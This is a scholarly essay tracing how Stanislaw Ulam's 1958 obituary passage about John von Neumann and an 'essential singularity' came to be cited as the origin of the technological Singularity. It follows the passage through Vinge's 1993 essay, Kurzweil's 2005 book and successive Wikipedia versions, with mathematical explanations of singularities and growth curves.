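# How Ulam's von Neumann Passage Became the Origin Citation for the Singularity

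## What Ulam wrote in 1958 and what it shows about von Neumann

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates intelligence greater than any human's, so that people living before it cannot know what comes after. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger readership in 2005. Both drew on a sentence from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend John von Neumann, in which Ulam mentioned a conversation about technology and "some essential singularity" in human history. Many later writers cite that sentence, the Ulam passage, as the origin of the idea or the word. They usually credit von Neumann, but whether he deserves the credit depends first on what Ulam wrote.

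Von Neumann (1903–1957) came from Budapest. He gave quantum theory a firm mathematical basis, founded game theory, shaped the design of early electronic computers and helped to build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. He was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he died. Ulam (1909–1984), who was Polish, invented the Monte Carlo method, which estimates answers by random sampling, and shares the credit for the design that made the hydrogen bomb work. The two met in 1935 at the train station in Warsaw, and Ulam sailed for Princeton that December. In *Adventures of a Mathematician*, a 2021 Institute for Advanced Study essay, George Dyson calls them "intellectually inseparable" from then until von Neumann's death, so few others were better placed than Ulam to report what von Neumann talked about in private.

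### The sentence in its paragraph

*John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) is a 49-page obituary in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, mostly about mathematics. The passage about a singularity is on page 5, among recollections of von Neumann's character and talk. Ulam wrote that one conversation "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the ..." The next paragraph is about von Neumann's sense of humor, and Ulam never returns to the idea of a singularity.

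Just before the passage, Ulam described von Neumann's fear that civilization might come to care less about abstract science, and quoted him as saying, "The interests of humanity may change". Ulam narrated the passage itself without quoting him. He did not record who raised the subject of technology, who drew the conclusion or who chose the word "singularity". Von Neumann must have been in the conversation, since the paragraph is about him, and presumably Ulam was too. Ulam wrote that progress "gives" the appearance of approaching a singularity, where one would expect "gave" if he were summarizing what somebody had said. The whole second half of the sentence can be read as Ulam's own comment, made in 1957, on what the two had been discussing.

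Ulam could be careful about who said what. On page 20 he recalled another conversation, in which he himself "advanced the fear" of a "Malthusian divergence", where science and technology would grow geometrically (by multiplication) and mathematics only arithmetically (by addition). Von Neumann answered that this might indeed be the case. If Ulam had summarized that conversation in one sentence, as he did the one on page 5, later readers might well have credited his mathematical figure of speech to von Neumann.

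The wording does not settle the matter either. "The history of the race" appears again on page 39, in Ulam's own prose, and Ulam (1991) marvels in his memoir, *Adventures of a mathematician*, that scribbles on a blackboard can change "the course of human affairs". He also liked to use technical terms in ordinary description, writing that von Neumann walked in small steps "with considerable random acceleration". But von Neumann had the same habit. In the paragraph right after the passage, Ulam remembered him commenting on historical and social events "with a mathematician's formulation", and an "essential singularity" in history would fit that description. We can confidently attribute to von Neumann only a part in a conversation on this subject.

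Ulam gave no date or place for the conversation. The friendship lasted more than twenty years, and the conversation could have taken place in almost any of them, though its theme best fits the years after the atomic bomb. He also didn't mention machines, let alone machines more intelligent than people. That idea is also absent from the obituary's long section on computing and its single paragraph on automata (abstract machines, some of them modeled on the nervous system), where it would have been relevant. The technology Ulam did name as transformative was nuclear energy. He wrote that von Neumann believed its release would change society more deeply than any earlier technological discovery. Vinge later read the passage as being about normal progress, not superhuman intellect, and the text supports that reading.

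Ulam's memoir, first published in 1976, would be the natural place for a fuller account, since he wrote in its opening pages that he had once undertaken a whole book on von Neumann's scientific life. A retelling there could supply a date or a speaker, but it could not corroborate the original, because it would come from the same witness about two decades after von Neumann's death. Some writers have left Ulam out and presented the sentence as von Neumann's own. In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, Smith points to an article that did this and dated the sentence 1958, the year after von Neumann died.

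### The draft that Oppenheimer read

The archives of the Institute for Advanced Study, where von Neumann had been a professor, hold a typed draft of the obituary and letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). Ulam wrote to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Institute's director and the wartime head of Los Alamos, on 30 December 1957. He called the article a "tentative and preliminary first draft", said he had "written in haste" to meet a deadline, and asked what he should leave out or add. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January 1958 that he "would not change a word". The *Bulletin*'s editors recorded receiving the article on 8 February, a year to the day after von Neumann's death.

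Ulam's passage on page 8 of the typescript is identical to the one the *Bulletin* printed. He had therefore written it within eleven months of von Neumann's death, and neither Oppenheimer nor a *Bulletin* editor added the phrase about the singularity later. The surrounding text did change before publication: the "divination" that von Neumann admired in others became "intuition", the description of him as a "very good" linguist became "excellent", and an anecdote about Civil War battlefields was added. The sentence about the singularity stayed the same, so it is hard to dismiss as a slip that Ulam would have caught on a second reading.

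The draft is not independent evidence, though, because Ulam wrote it too. He was working from memory and against a deadline, and the conversation was at least ten months old and may have been much older. Oppenheimer's approval adds little evidence. In his short note, he praised the article as a whole, including its mixture of the "intimate and formal", but did not mention this conversation.

### "Can We Survive Technology?"

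Von Neumann's own published writing is better evidence of his views on runaway technology. In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to imagine the next 25 years. *Americans to Celebrate* (Ellenberg, 2025) names the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren among them. Von Neumann's contribution, *Can we survive technology?* (1955), describes a "rapidly maturing crisis".

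Von Neumann's argument depends on the earth's limited size. He reasoned that faster technology had mainly enlarged the area over which people act. It had done less to shorten the time things take, because human reaction times and habits largely set the pace. Armies, markets and states did bigger things in the same time, and from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth they always had more room to expand into. That room had served as a safety factor, and it was running out. In war, he argued, existing nations would soon be as unstable as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

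Von Neumann described the technologies he expected to make this worse by 1980. He thought nuclear power might make energy free within a few decades, and that automation and communications would keep improving. He gave most space to deliberate climate control, for instance by spreading colored matter on ice fields so that they absorb more sunlight and melt. He rejected bans because he thought the danger of these technologies was inseparable from their usefulness, and because an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could exist only if the world had already solved its political problem. He would have preferred to abolish war but doubted that people would manage it. He thought people would instead have to make a long series of small, correct decisions, which would require "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

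Some of the essay is close to the Ulam passage. Von Neumann wrote that technological evolution was "still accelerating", that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end, and that the political and social changes that follow new technology cannot be predicted. But the essay does not use the word "singularity", and the trouble it describes comes from growth that meets a fixed limit rather than growth that runs away to infinity. Von Neumann was also more hopeful in the essay. He thought the human species seems to have "a congenital ability to come through" such tests, whereas in the Ulam passage human affairs "could not continue", though the qualification "as we know them" leaves some room to reconcile the two. Ulam cited the essay in the obituary, but only for its speculation about climate, and did not connect it with the conversation.

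The essay makes it quite believable that von Neumann held the general view in the Ulam passage, that technology is accelerating toward a break in history. It does not support the further claim that he foresaw machines of superhuman intelligence. The computers he described in 1955 did calculations and accounts, and he expected them to take on industrial control and economic planning. However, the writer Konstantin Kakaes relates that von Neumann woke one night in early 1945 and told his wife, Klari, that he was helping to create "a monster whose influence is going to change history". According to her, computers scared him more than the bomb did. This story is second-hand and does not explain what he feared about computers, but it makes it somewhat more likely that he and Ulam had computers in mind, among other things.

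### The mathematics of the phrase

"Essential singularity" is a standard term in complex analysis, the study of functions of a complex number z (a number with a real and an imaginary part). A singularity is a point where such a function breaks down. The functions sin(z)/z, 1/z and e^(1/z) are all undefined at z = 0, but they behave quite differently on the way there:

| Function | z = 0.1 | z = −0.1 | z = 0.01 | z = −0.01 |
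|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(z)/z | 0.9983 | 0.9983 | 0.99998 | 0.99998 |
| 1/z | 10 | −10 | 100 | −100 |
| e^(1/z) | about 22,026 | about 0.000045 | about 2.7 × 10^43 | about 3.7 × 10^−44 |

As z approaches 0, sin(z)/z approaches 1. Defining the function to be 1 at zero fills the gap, so mathematicians call this singularity removable. The function 1/z has a pole at zero, where its size grows without limit from every direction, but multiplying by z cancels it. Multiplying e^(1/z) by a power of z never cancels its singularity. This function grows without limit as z approaches zero from the positive side and shrinks to zero from the negative side. Along the imaginary axis, its size stays at exactly 1 while its value circles the origin faster and faster. The singularity is essential because the function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Émile Picard proved that in any disc around such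 a point, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception (here, zero).

In Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that Ulam meant "essential" in its mathematical sense, not as filler. She takes the phrase to stand for a breakdown of predictability, because a function cannot be expanded in a series at such a point and so cannot be used to work out what happens next. Her mathematics needs two corrections. She says that her example, exp(−1/x), goes to zero, but this is true only from the right; at x = −0.1 it is about 22,026. And e^(1/z) does have a series around zero, the Laurent series 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + …, whose infinitely many negative powers make the singularity essential. Her main point still holds, because the function's values do not approach a single limit near the point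 and so cannot be used to predict what happens there.

The next page of the obituary has a better argument for the technical reading. Ulam wrote there that von Neumann's encyclopedic knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". This too is a term from complex analysis, for extending a function from a region where it is known to other regions. Any two extensions to the same connected region must agree. For example, the sum 1 + z + z² + z³ + … converges only when |z| < 1, where it equals 1/(1 − z), but that formula works everywhere except at z = 1, where it has a pole. In Ulam's metaphor, the known region is the past, the extension is the forecast, and singularities are the points through which no such extension can pass. The draft he sent to Oppenheimer had "analytic prolongation", which is close to the French name for the method. Someone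 changed this to the usual English term before printing, so the technical vocabulary on these pages did get attention.

The ordinary reading, in which "essential" just means fundamental and a "singularity" is a unique event, still has some support. The phrase "some essential singularity" is loose, and the natural mathematical image for progress that accelerates to infinity is a pole. An essential singularity like that of e^(1/z) also doesn't block continuation in the complex plane, since one can go around it, although there is no way around it in history, which runs along a line. Even so, I think Ulam probably borrowed the term on purpose, without intending every property of e^(1/z) to carry over. That guess would be unsafe if it rested on any one of these details, but an expert writing for a mathematical journal can hardly have used the two words together without hearing the technical sense.

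Ulam's sentence doesn't support much more than this. It allows equally for doom and for a transformation that people survive. Ulam also wrote of the "appearance of approaching" a singularity, which suggests that people can see it coming, even if they can't see past it. Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, goes further and takes the original singularity to be an event that nothing beforehand could predict, and perhaps "another name for doomsday".

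"Ever accelerating" progress does not have to end in a singularity. A quantity that grows in proportion to its size, such as one that doubles every year, speeds up forever. After 50 years it is about 10^15 times larger, but it is still finite on every date. A singularity requires growth that is faster than exponential. If the rate of growth is proportional to the square of the quantity, the result is a curve such as 1/(T − t), where t is the time and T is a fixed date. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If T is 50 years away, the quantity starts at 0.02, reaches 1 after 49 years and 10 about five weeks before the end, and becomes infinite at T. When Ulam and von Neumann put growth into numbers, they described exponential growth, which has no such date. In Ulam's Malthusian divergence, technology increased in a geometrical ratio. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short article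 from the mid-1950s, von Neumann estimated that the total capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown about a thousandfold in ten years.

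## How Vernor Vinge found and used the passage

Vinge wrote about the consequences of artificially raised intelligence in 1966 and, by his own account, called them a singularity in 1982. His earliest known citation of Ulam dates from 1993. He later explained that he had been looking for precursors, and the dates of these texts support this. Von Neumann may have had the idea before Vinge, but there is no sign that Vinge got the idea or the word from him.

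### The idea and the word before 1993

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In March 1966, the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence. In a 2003 interview with the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge said that the end of the story touched on how radically things might change, though it didn't use the term "singularity". He said he first used the term in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University.

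That date depends on Vinge's memory, but he gave the same year in interviews in 2001, 2003 and 2008. In the 2008 interview, which David Orban published after Vinge's death as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge added that the roboticist Hans Moravec had agreed with everything he said at the conference except the word "singularity". Moravec expected to take part in the change himself and thought it would look smooth and intelligible from the inside. Vinge is the only source for this exchange too, but people tend to remember an objection like that, so the story makes it more likely that he used the word in 1982.

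Vinge first used the word "singularity" in print in a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own essays, he calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." *Singularity*, an entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, quotes the column as its earliest example and still requests older ones. Vinge predicted in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this was already a problem for science fiction writers, who needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible in a story set more than a century ahead.

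Vinge does not mention von Neumann or Ulam in the lines that the dictionary's editors quote, and his later account makes it unlikely that he named them elsewhere in the column. His image also came from physics, where the equations of general relativity stop giving answers at the center of a black hole, while Ulam's phrase comes from complex analysis. If Vinge had been borrowing from Ulam, he would probably have kept "essential", or at least the theme of ever faster progress, but neither is in the quoted lines. This evidence is not conclusive, because Vinge was a mathematician and could have read the obituary years earlier and forgotten it. However, "singularity" was an ordinary word in his profession, so he did not need to get it from Ulam.

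Before 1993 at least one other writer also credited the word to Vinge. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", published in *Analog* in April 1989, a character describes Singularity as a future time that Vinge envisioned, when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. Stiegler named Vinge and not von Neumann, although the description is closer to the Ulam passage than to Vinge's own definition, because it covers accelerating change and doesn't mention superhuman intelligence.

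### The 1993 essay

In March 1993 Vinge spoke at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), his essay for the symposium, sets out his argument before turning to its history. Citing the acceleration of technological progress, he predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, which would come when technology created entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways this could happen: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human intellect itself. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

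Vinge expected greater intelligence to speed up all progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, on ever shorter time scales. He compared this to the earlier jump from animals to people. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He thought entities that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as radically as people differ from the lower animals. Vinge called this event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

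Vinge brought in Ulam only after this. After saying that very few people in the 1950s saw the Singularity coming, he introduced Ulam's whole sentence with the words "Stan Ulam paraphrased John von Neumann as saying". He added, "Von Neumann even uses the term singularity", although the word may have been Ulam's. With these two remarks, Vinge presented a friend's recollection of a conversation as a statement by von Neumann.

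In the same paragraph, he suggested that von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. For this he cited the molecular biologist Gunther Stent's book on the end of progress, *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969).

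Vinge returned to Stent later in the essay, when he imagined a world in which the Singularity never comes. In that world, computer hardware levels off in the early 2000s because nobody manages to automate the increasingly complex design work. Superhuman intelligence never emerges, and people enjoy a golden age that is also the end of progress. So in Vinge's view, the normal progress he found in the Ulam passage would stall if it never produced superhuman intelligence. He disagreed with von Neumann, as he read him, about what drives the process.

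Vinge put this history together by looking backward from his own idea, but he presented it by decade, with the Ulam passage in the 1950s, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and then the spread of the idea up to the 1980s, where he cited his own 1966 story and the *Omni* column. That order can easily mislead readers into seeing a line of descent from von Neumann to Vinge.

Vinge also let anyone copy or translate the essay in any medium, as long as they kept the whole text and its notice. NASA's technical reports server hosted it too. The quotation therefore circulated with the words that introduce it.

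### What Vinge said about von Neumann later

In an interview in the January 2001 issue of the science fiction magazine *Locus*, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge described how the passage got into his essay. NASA had asked him for a talk in "'92 or '93", and he wrote an essay in which he "also tried to look at precursors". He mentioned Ulam's obituary of von Neumann and said that von Neumann's notion "was not quite the same thing" as his own. In his view, he and von Neumann both expected technological progress to make the future unknowable, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than people.

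This is good evidence about the order of events. Vinge had some reason to stress the difference, since it protects his claim to originality, but no such reason to volunteer that he had a famous predecessor. He did not explain how he learned of the obituary. It had appeared in a major journal of his own profession, so he could have found it himself, or someone could have pointed it out to him.

Vinge's summary of von Neumann's idea is less reliable. Ulam did not address whether people could know beforehand what would come after the singularity. The mathematical meaning of "singularity" can suggest unknowability, but this was Vinge's own theme, and he seems to have read it into Ulam's passage.

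He did this again in his notes for a talk in September 2005. Vinge (2005) listed radical changes with which to compare the Singularity, including fire, agriculture and the printing press, though he thought the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was perhaps a closer analogy. He also listed the notion that technological progress may become "incomprehensibly complex and rapid", and cited Ulam for it. Ulam had described progress as ever accelerating but had not called it incomprehensible. In the reference list, Vinge described the obituary as "John von Neumann using the term 'singularity' with regard to tech progress", now without the word "paraphrased". He also explained in the notes that he took the name from mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost and nothing needs to become infinite, and from physics, where it is a place where the rules change profoundly.

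By 2008 other people were adding details. Orban told Vinge that von Neumann and Ulam had developed the concept in the 1940s, although Ulam never dated the conversation. Vinge did not correct this, but he again distinguished rapid progress from superhuman intelligence. He said von Neumann's vision of progress too fast for people to understand probably won't come true unless someone makes or becomes something smarter than humans.

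Vinge did not always mention von Neumann. When Blaschke asked him in 2003 whether his conception had changed, he offered some "historical clarification" and named only Good as an earlier writer. That year he also wrote comments on his 1993 essay, and the two were published together as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*. In the comments, he said he had looked closely at Good's paper and found it even more insightful than the part he had quoted, but he did not comment on the Ulam passage. These omissions prove little by themselves, but they suggest that the passage mattered less to Vinge than to many of the writers who later quoted it.

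### A wrong title and a missing word

In his 1993 source list, Vinge cited the obituary with the correct volume, issue, month and page numbers but the wrong title. He called it "Tribute to John von Neumann", but the American Mathematical Society's *Contents of Volume 64, Number 3* (1958) lists Ulam's article as "John von Neumann 1903-1957".

Vinge might have used the name of the whole issue, a 129-page memorial with Ulam's article followed by seven others on von Neumann's work, although the Society sells it as *John von Neumann, 1903–1957* (American Mathematical Society, 1958) and describes it as "A memorial". The word "tribute" could still come from the issue's front pages, which the contents list does not itemize. Otherwise, Vinge either wrote a description that was then taken for a title or got it from someone else. He used it again in 2005, and it remains in the 2013 anthology.

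The mistake helps trace copies. A writer who consulted the *Bulletin* article would have seen the real title, so one who cites a "Tribute to John von Neumann" probably took the reference from Vinge or from someone who copied him. This is not proof, because "tribute" is a natural word for an obituary, and both Vinge and the later writer could have used an older source. A correct title does not prove independence either, since a careful author or editor could find the quotation in Vinge's essay and then look up the article.

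The essay circulates in several versions, so the wording around the quotation provides further clues. The online library of the arts group FoAM has a revised long copy, *The Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), and Kurzweil's site has another, *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993). A shorter text, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), carries a notice that a "slightly changed version" appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*.

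| Version | People in the 1950s | Von Neumann | Number of the Ulam source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's own site | "very few who saw it" | "still thinking of normal progress" | 27 |
| Vinge at FoAM and Vinge on Kurzweil's site | "very few who saw it" | "thinking of normal progress" | 28 |
| Vinge, shorter text | "very few saw it" | "thinking of normal progress" | 1 |
| Vinge, 2013 anthology | "very few foresaw it" | "thinking of normal progress" | none |

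"Still" makes von Neumann sound as if he was approaching Vinge's idea but had not yet reached it. Without it, the sentence only contrasts two ideas. Someone probably removed the word deliberately, because the long copies that lack it also contain other deliberate changes. These include a new source for Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which moved Ulam from reference 27 to 28, and an altered quotation from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. Vinge himself most likely made these revisions.

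A later author who writes "still thinking of normal progress" has therefore probably used the text on Vinge's site or a copy of it. The shorter text and the anthology also hyphenate "ever-accelerating", which Ulam's original does not. The hyphen is weaker evidence, since copy editors often add such hyphens on their own.

### Between 1958 and 1993

The obituary remained available in these years. The American Mathematical Society's catalogue lists the memorial issue as a softcover book dated 1966, and the obituary appeared again in 1982 as *Biographies [John von Neumann, 1903-1957]* (Ulam, 1982). According to the abstract, this version covers von Neumann's life briefly, says a few words about his personal characteristics, and then discusses his scientific achievements. The Ulam passage belongs with the personal characteristics, so readers would have found it there if that part was complete.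 The 1982 version came out in the same year as Vinge's panel, but nothing connects the two, and Vinge cited the 1958 issue.

No quotation of the passage by another writer has turned up from before 1993, whether in a biography of von Neumann or in a book about the future. One may still exist, because much of the printed material from those 35 years is not searchable online, and a one-sentence quotation is easy to miss, especially if no index lists the word "singularity". Biographers had good reason to read the obituary closely. Vinge may have found the sentence in one of their books, which could also explain where he got the wrong title.

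## How Kurzweil and reference works came to credit von Neumann

Readers of Vinge's essay could see that the sentence was Ulam's, and that Vinge did not think it was about superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil left out Vinge's doubt, moved Ulam's name to an endnote and shortened the sentence so that it reads like something von Neumann said. Reviewers and encyclopedia editors later credited von Neumann even more strongly.

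### The quotation in *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, used the passage early in his first chapter. He wrote that in the 1950s von Neumann, "the legendary information theorist", "was quoted as saying" it. His version differs from Ulam's as follows:

| Ulam, 1958 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
|---|---|
| "One conversation centered on" | left out |
| "the ever accelerating progress of technology" | the same, with a hyphen in "ever-accelerating" |
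| "and changes in the mode of human life, which" | an ellipsis |
| from "gives the appearance" to "could not continue" | the same |

The ellipsis openly marks an omission, but the two cuts together turn a description into an assertion. Ulam's sentence says that a conversation "centered" on a topic, then comments on that topic in a clause beginning with "which", so nobody could have spoken it as a statement. Without the opening words and "which", "gives" becomes the main verb, and the rest reads as a complete claim that von Neumann could have made aloud. The cut also removes the changes in human life, so that technology alone approaches the singularity.

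Kurzweil discussed the sentence twice in the chapter without naming Ulam, but his endnote begins "John von Neumann, paraphrased by Stanislaw Ulam". So he knew that he had a paraphrase, although he wrote "quoted" in the text. Like Vinge, he used the word "paraphrased", gave the obituary the wrong title, "Tribute to John von Neumann", and cited the same volume, part and page numbers. He almost certainly took the passage from Vinge's essay, which he quoted at length later in the chapter. He did not mention Vinge's comment that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

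The rest of the endnote is a short biography that isn't fully reliable. Kurzweil dated von Neumann's work on the MANIAC computer to the late 1930s, but von Neumann's computer project at Princeton began after the Second World War.

### What Kurzweil drew from it

Kurzweil wrote that von Neumann "makes two important observations here: acceleration and singularity." He took the first to mean that human progress is exponential, not linear, and the second to mean that exponential growth starts almost unnoticeably and turns explosive beyond "the knee of the curve".

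Ulam's sentence supports only part of this. Progress can keep speeding up without being exponential, as a quantity that grows with the square of time does. Kurzweil added the knee himself, and it is mathematically doubtful. The physicist Theodore Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter have both objected that an exponential curve has no knee. Such a curve grows by the same factor over equal intervals of time, so each interval is a scaled copy of the others, and the bend people see depends on how the axes are drawn.

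Kurzweil's own theory, the law of accelerating returns, holds that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next, and that technology continues biological evolution. In an appendix he put a simple version into equations. He assumed that the speed of computation, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. This gives dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, so W grows exponentially.

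Kurzweil then let the resources that people devote to computing grow exponentially as well. The equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(bt)·W, where b is the growth rate of those resources. The logarithm of W then grows exponentially, so W grows as a double exponential. He saw the same pattern in the history of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he compared 49 calculators and computers and found that the speed a given sum could buy had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

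Even a double exponential is finite on every date. Kurzweil pointed out that W would reach infinity at a definite time if dW/dt = W², but he thought infinite knowledge was hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. So his Singularity contains no mathematical singularity. He expected growth rates to "remain finite" and the change merely to "appear to rupture the fabric of human history", at least for people who had not enhanced their own minds. Ulam's phrase "gives the appearance" fits this view, but his word "essential" does not, and Kurzweil didn't comment on it. He explained "singularity" with the function 1/x, which has a pole at zero.

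The passage also fits Kurzweil's definition better than Vinge's. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period when technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, which nearly restates Ulam's sentence. Vinge required greater-than-human intelligence, which Ulam did not mention. The two definitions differ partly in emphasis, because Kurzweil also expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence. But he treated superhuman intelligence as a product of the long acceleration in technology, whereas Vinge thought it would trigger the runaway change.

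People were arguing about these two meanings before Kurzweil's book came out. In a letter printed in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to an article that had defined the Singularity by the rapid pace of change. Yudkowsky (2001) reposted the letter to a mailing list in *Re: What is the singularity?*. He wrote that the article's definition was "not the historical meaning of the Singularity", although people often used the word that way. He was right if the history begins with Vinge, but if it begins with the Ulam passage, the pace-of-change meaning came first. Crediting von Neumann therefore makes Kurzweil's meaning the older one, though Kurzweil did not argue this himself.

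### What Kurzweil added between 2001 and 2005

Kurzweil had been using the shortened quotation for at least four years. On 24 February 2001, in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, Molloy (2001) copied a précis of the planned book from Kurzweil's website to a mailing list. The quotation in the précis already lacks the same words, and it is identical in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which has nearly the same text. Kurzweil's website also republished Vinge's essay in February 2001. Kurzweil cited Vinge's 1993 paper in the précis, so he must have known of it by then, and he may have read it years earlier. Neither 2001 text has the hyphen in "ever accelerating", so an editor of the book may have added it.

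In 2001 Kurzweil quoted the passage only as the first item in a short history of the word, just before Good and Vinge. He drew no "observations" from it and did not say that von Neumann was first. He did both in the book, where he opened his case for exponential growth with the quotation and, in discussing the word's history, called von Neumann's "statement" the "first reference to the Singularity" as an event that could rupture the fabric of human history. That image came from Kurzweil's own 2001 definition of the Singularity as change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Describing the Ulam passage in these terms made von Neumann's idea sound the same as Kurzweil's.

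Kurzweil later wrote a foreword to *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann's unfinished last book. According to a January 2013 copy of Wikipedia's article on the technological singularity, the foreword also cites von Neumann's use of the term. Readers could thus find Kurzweil's attribution inside one of von Neumann's own books.

Some readers repeated the claim without the endnote. In *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, a 2011 review for *Philosophy Now*, Williams wrote that von Neumann was the first to apply the word "singularity" to the transformative impact of technology. He stated this as fact in his second sentence and did not mention Ulam. He probably got the claim from the book he was reviewing.

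### Wikipedia's changing wording

Wikipedia's editors have credited von Neumann in several ways. Stored copies of the article show how it read on particular days, but not when or why editors changed it.

| Copy | Credit to von Neumann | "ever" in the introductory quotation | "the mode of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | "coined" the term | present | present |
| Undated, 2017 or later | "first use of the concept" | missing | present |
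| 2024 | first person to use the concept | missing | present |
| December 2026 | "first person known to have discussed" a singularity in technological progress | missing | missing |

In the 2013 copy, the editors wrote that von Neumann coined "singularity" to describe technological acceleration with an unpredictable outcome. Further down, they wrote that Vinge "originally coined" the term "technological singularity". Both claims could be true, since the first is about a word and the second is about a phrase. But Ulam did not report that von Neumann chose the word, which he would have had to do to coin it. The editors also wrote that von Neumann "spoke of" ever accelerating progress, and then put Ulam's narration in quotation marks as if it were von Neumann's speech.

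The undated copy is on a Hungarian university's server and cites a survey from 2017. Its editors described the source more carefully, saying in the introduction that Ulam was reporting a discussion, but their claim of "first use of the concept" was less careful than "coined". It credits von Neumann with more, because someone can use a word before anyone has the concept that it later names. One copy from 2024 tags a similar claim as needing verification, and a copy from May 2025 has no claim of priority. By December 2026 an editor had restored a claim of priority with the word "known", which allows for an earlier source.

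The same version reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". People who look up the word because of such remarks will find von Neumann named as the first to discuss it.

A plainer mistake appeared lower in the article. In 2013 the editors named Vinge and Kurzweil as writers who define the singularity by the creation of superintelligence. In the undated copy and one from 2024, von Neumann comes first in that list, which the Ulam passage does not support. In the December 2026 version, Good replaces him.

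Editors also changed Ulam's words inside the quotation marks. One dropped "ever" from the quotation in the introduction without adding an ellipsis, although the full sentence further down the page was still correct. A later edit also removed "the mode of", leaving "changes in human life". These cuts hardly affect the meaning, but like the "Tribute" title, they help to trace copies. A writer who quotes Ulam on "the accelerating progress of technology", without "ever", probably took the words from Wikipedia or from someone who copied it.

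### Dictionary dates and invented dates

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction starts its entry with Vinge's *Omni* column, published 25 years after Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. The entry also quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge described the obituary, so the editors had a lead to the older text. Their definition seems broad enough to include it too, since it covers the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society and mentions artificial intelligence only as a special case.

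The dictionary's editors don't explain why the entry begins in 1983. Perhaps nobody submitted Ulam's sentence. The dictionary depends on volunteers, and one of them, who goes by Treesong, sent in both the 1983 column and the 2001 interview. The editors may also not regard "some essential singularity" as the same term. Ulam used the phrase once, as a figure of speech, while most of the later writers in the entry treat "the Singularity" as an established name. The 1983 date is good evidence for when that name began to appear in print, but Ulam had plainly applied the word to technology before then.

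Writers have guessed at the date of the conversation itself. Wikipedia's editors in 2013 put it in the mid-1950s, Orban put it in the 1940s, and the article that Smith criticized put it in 1958, which is impossible. Kurzweil was technically correct that von Neumann "was quoted" in the 1950s, because Ulam published the obituary in 1958, but readers can easily mistake this for the date when von Neumann spoke.

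### Earlier claims to the idea

Von Neumann's claim to the idea is weaker than his claim to the word, because other writers described accelerating progress or self-improving machines long before the obituary. According to the 2013 copy of Wikipedia's article, Friedrich Engels wrote in the mid-nineteenth century that science advances in proportion to the "mass of knowledge" it inherits from earlier generations. This is the same assumption as Kurzweil's dW/dt = kW, which leads to exponential growth. Acceleration, the first of the two observations Kurzweil credited to von Neumann, was therefore about a century old.

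The same copy includes an 1847 remark by R. Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, about a new mechanical calculator. Thornton worried that it would harm schoolchildren, and asked whether such machines might one day find a way "to remedy all their own defects" and produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind". He probably meant this more as a joke than a forecast, but a machine that improves itself until people can't understand its ideas is closer to Vinge's Singularity than anything in the Ulam passage. In 1951, while von Neumann was still alive, the mathematician Alan Turing said quite seriously that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control.

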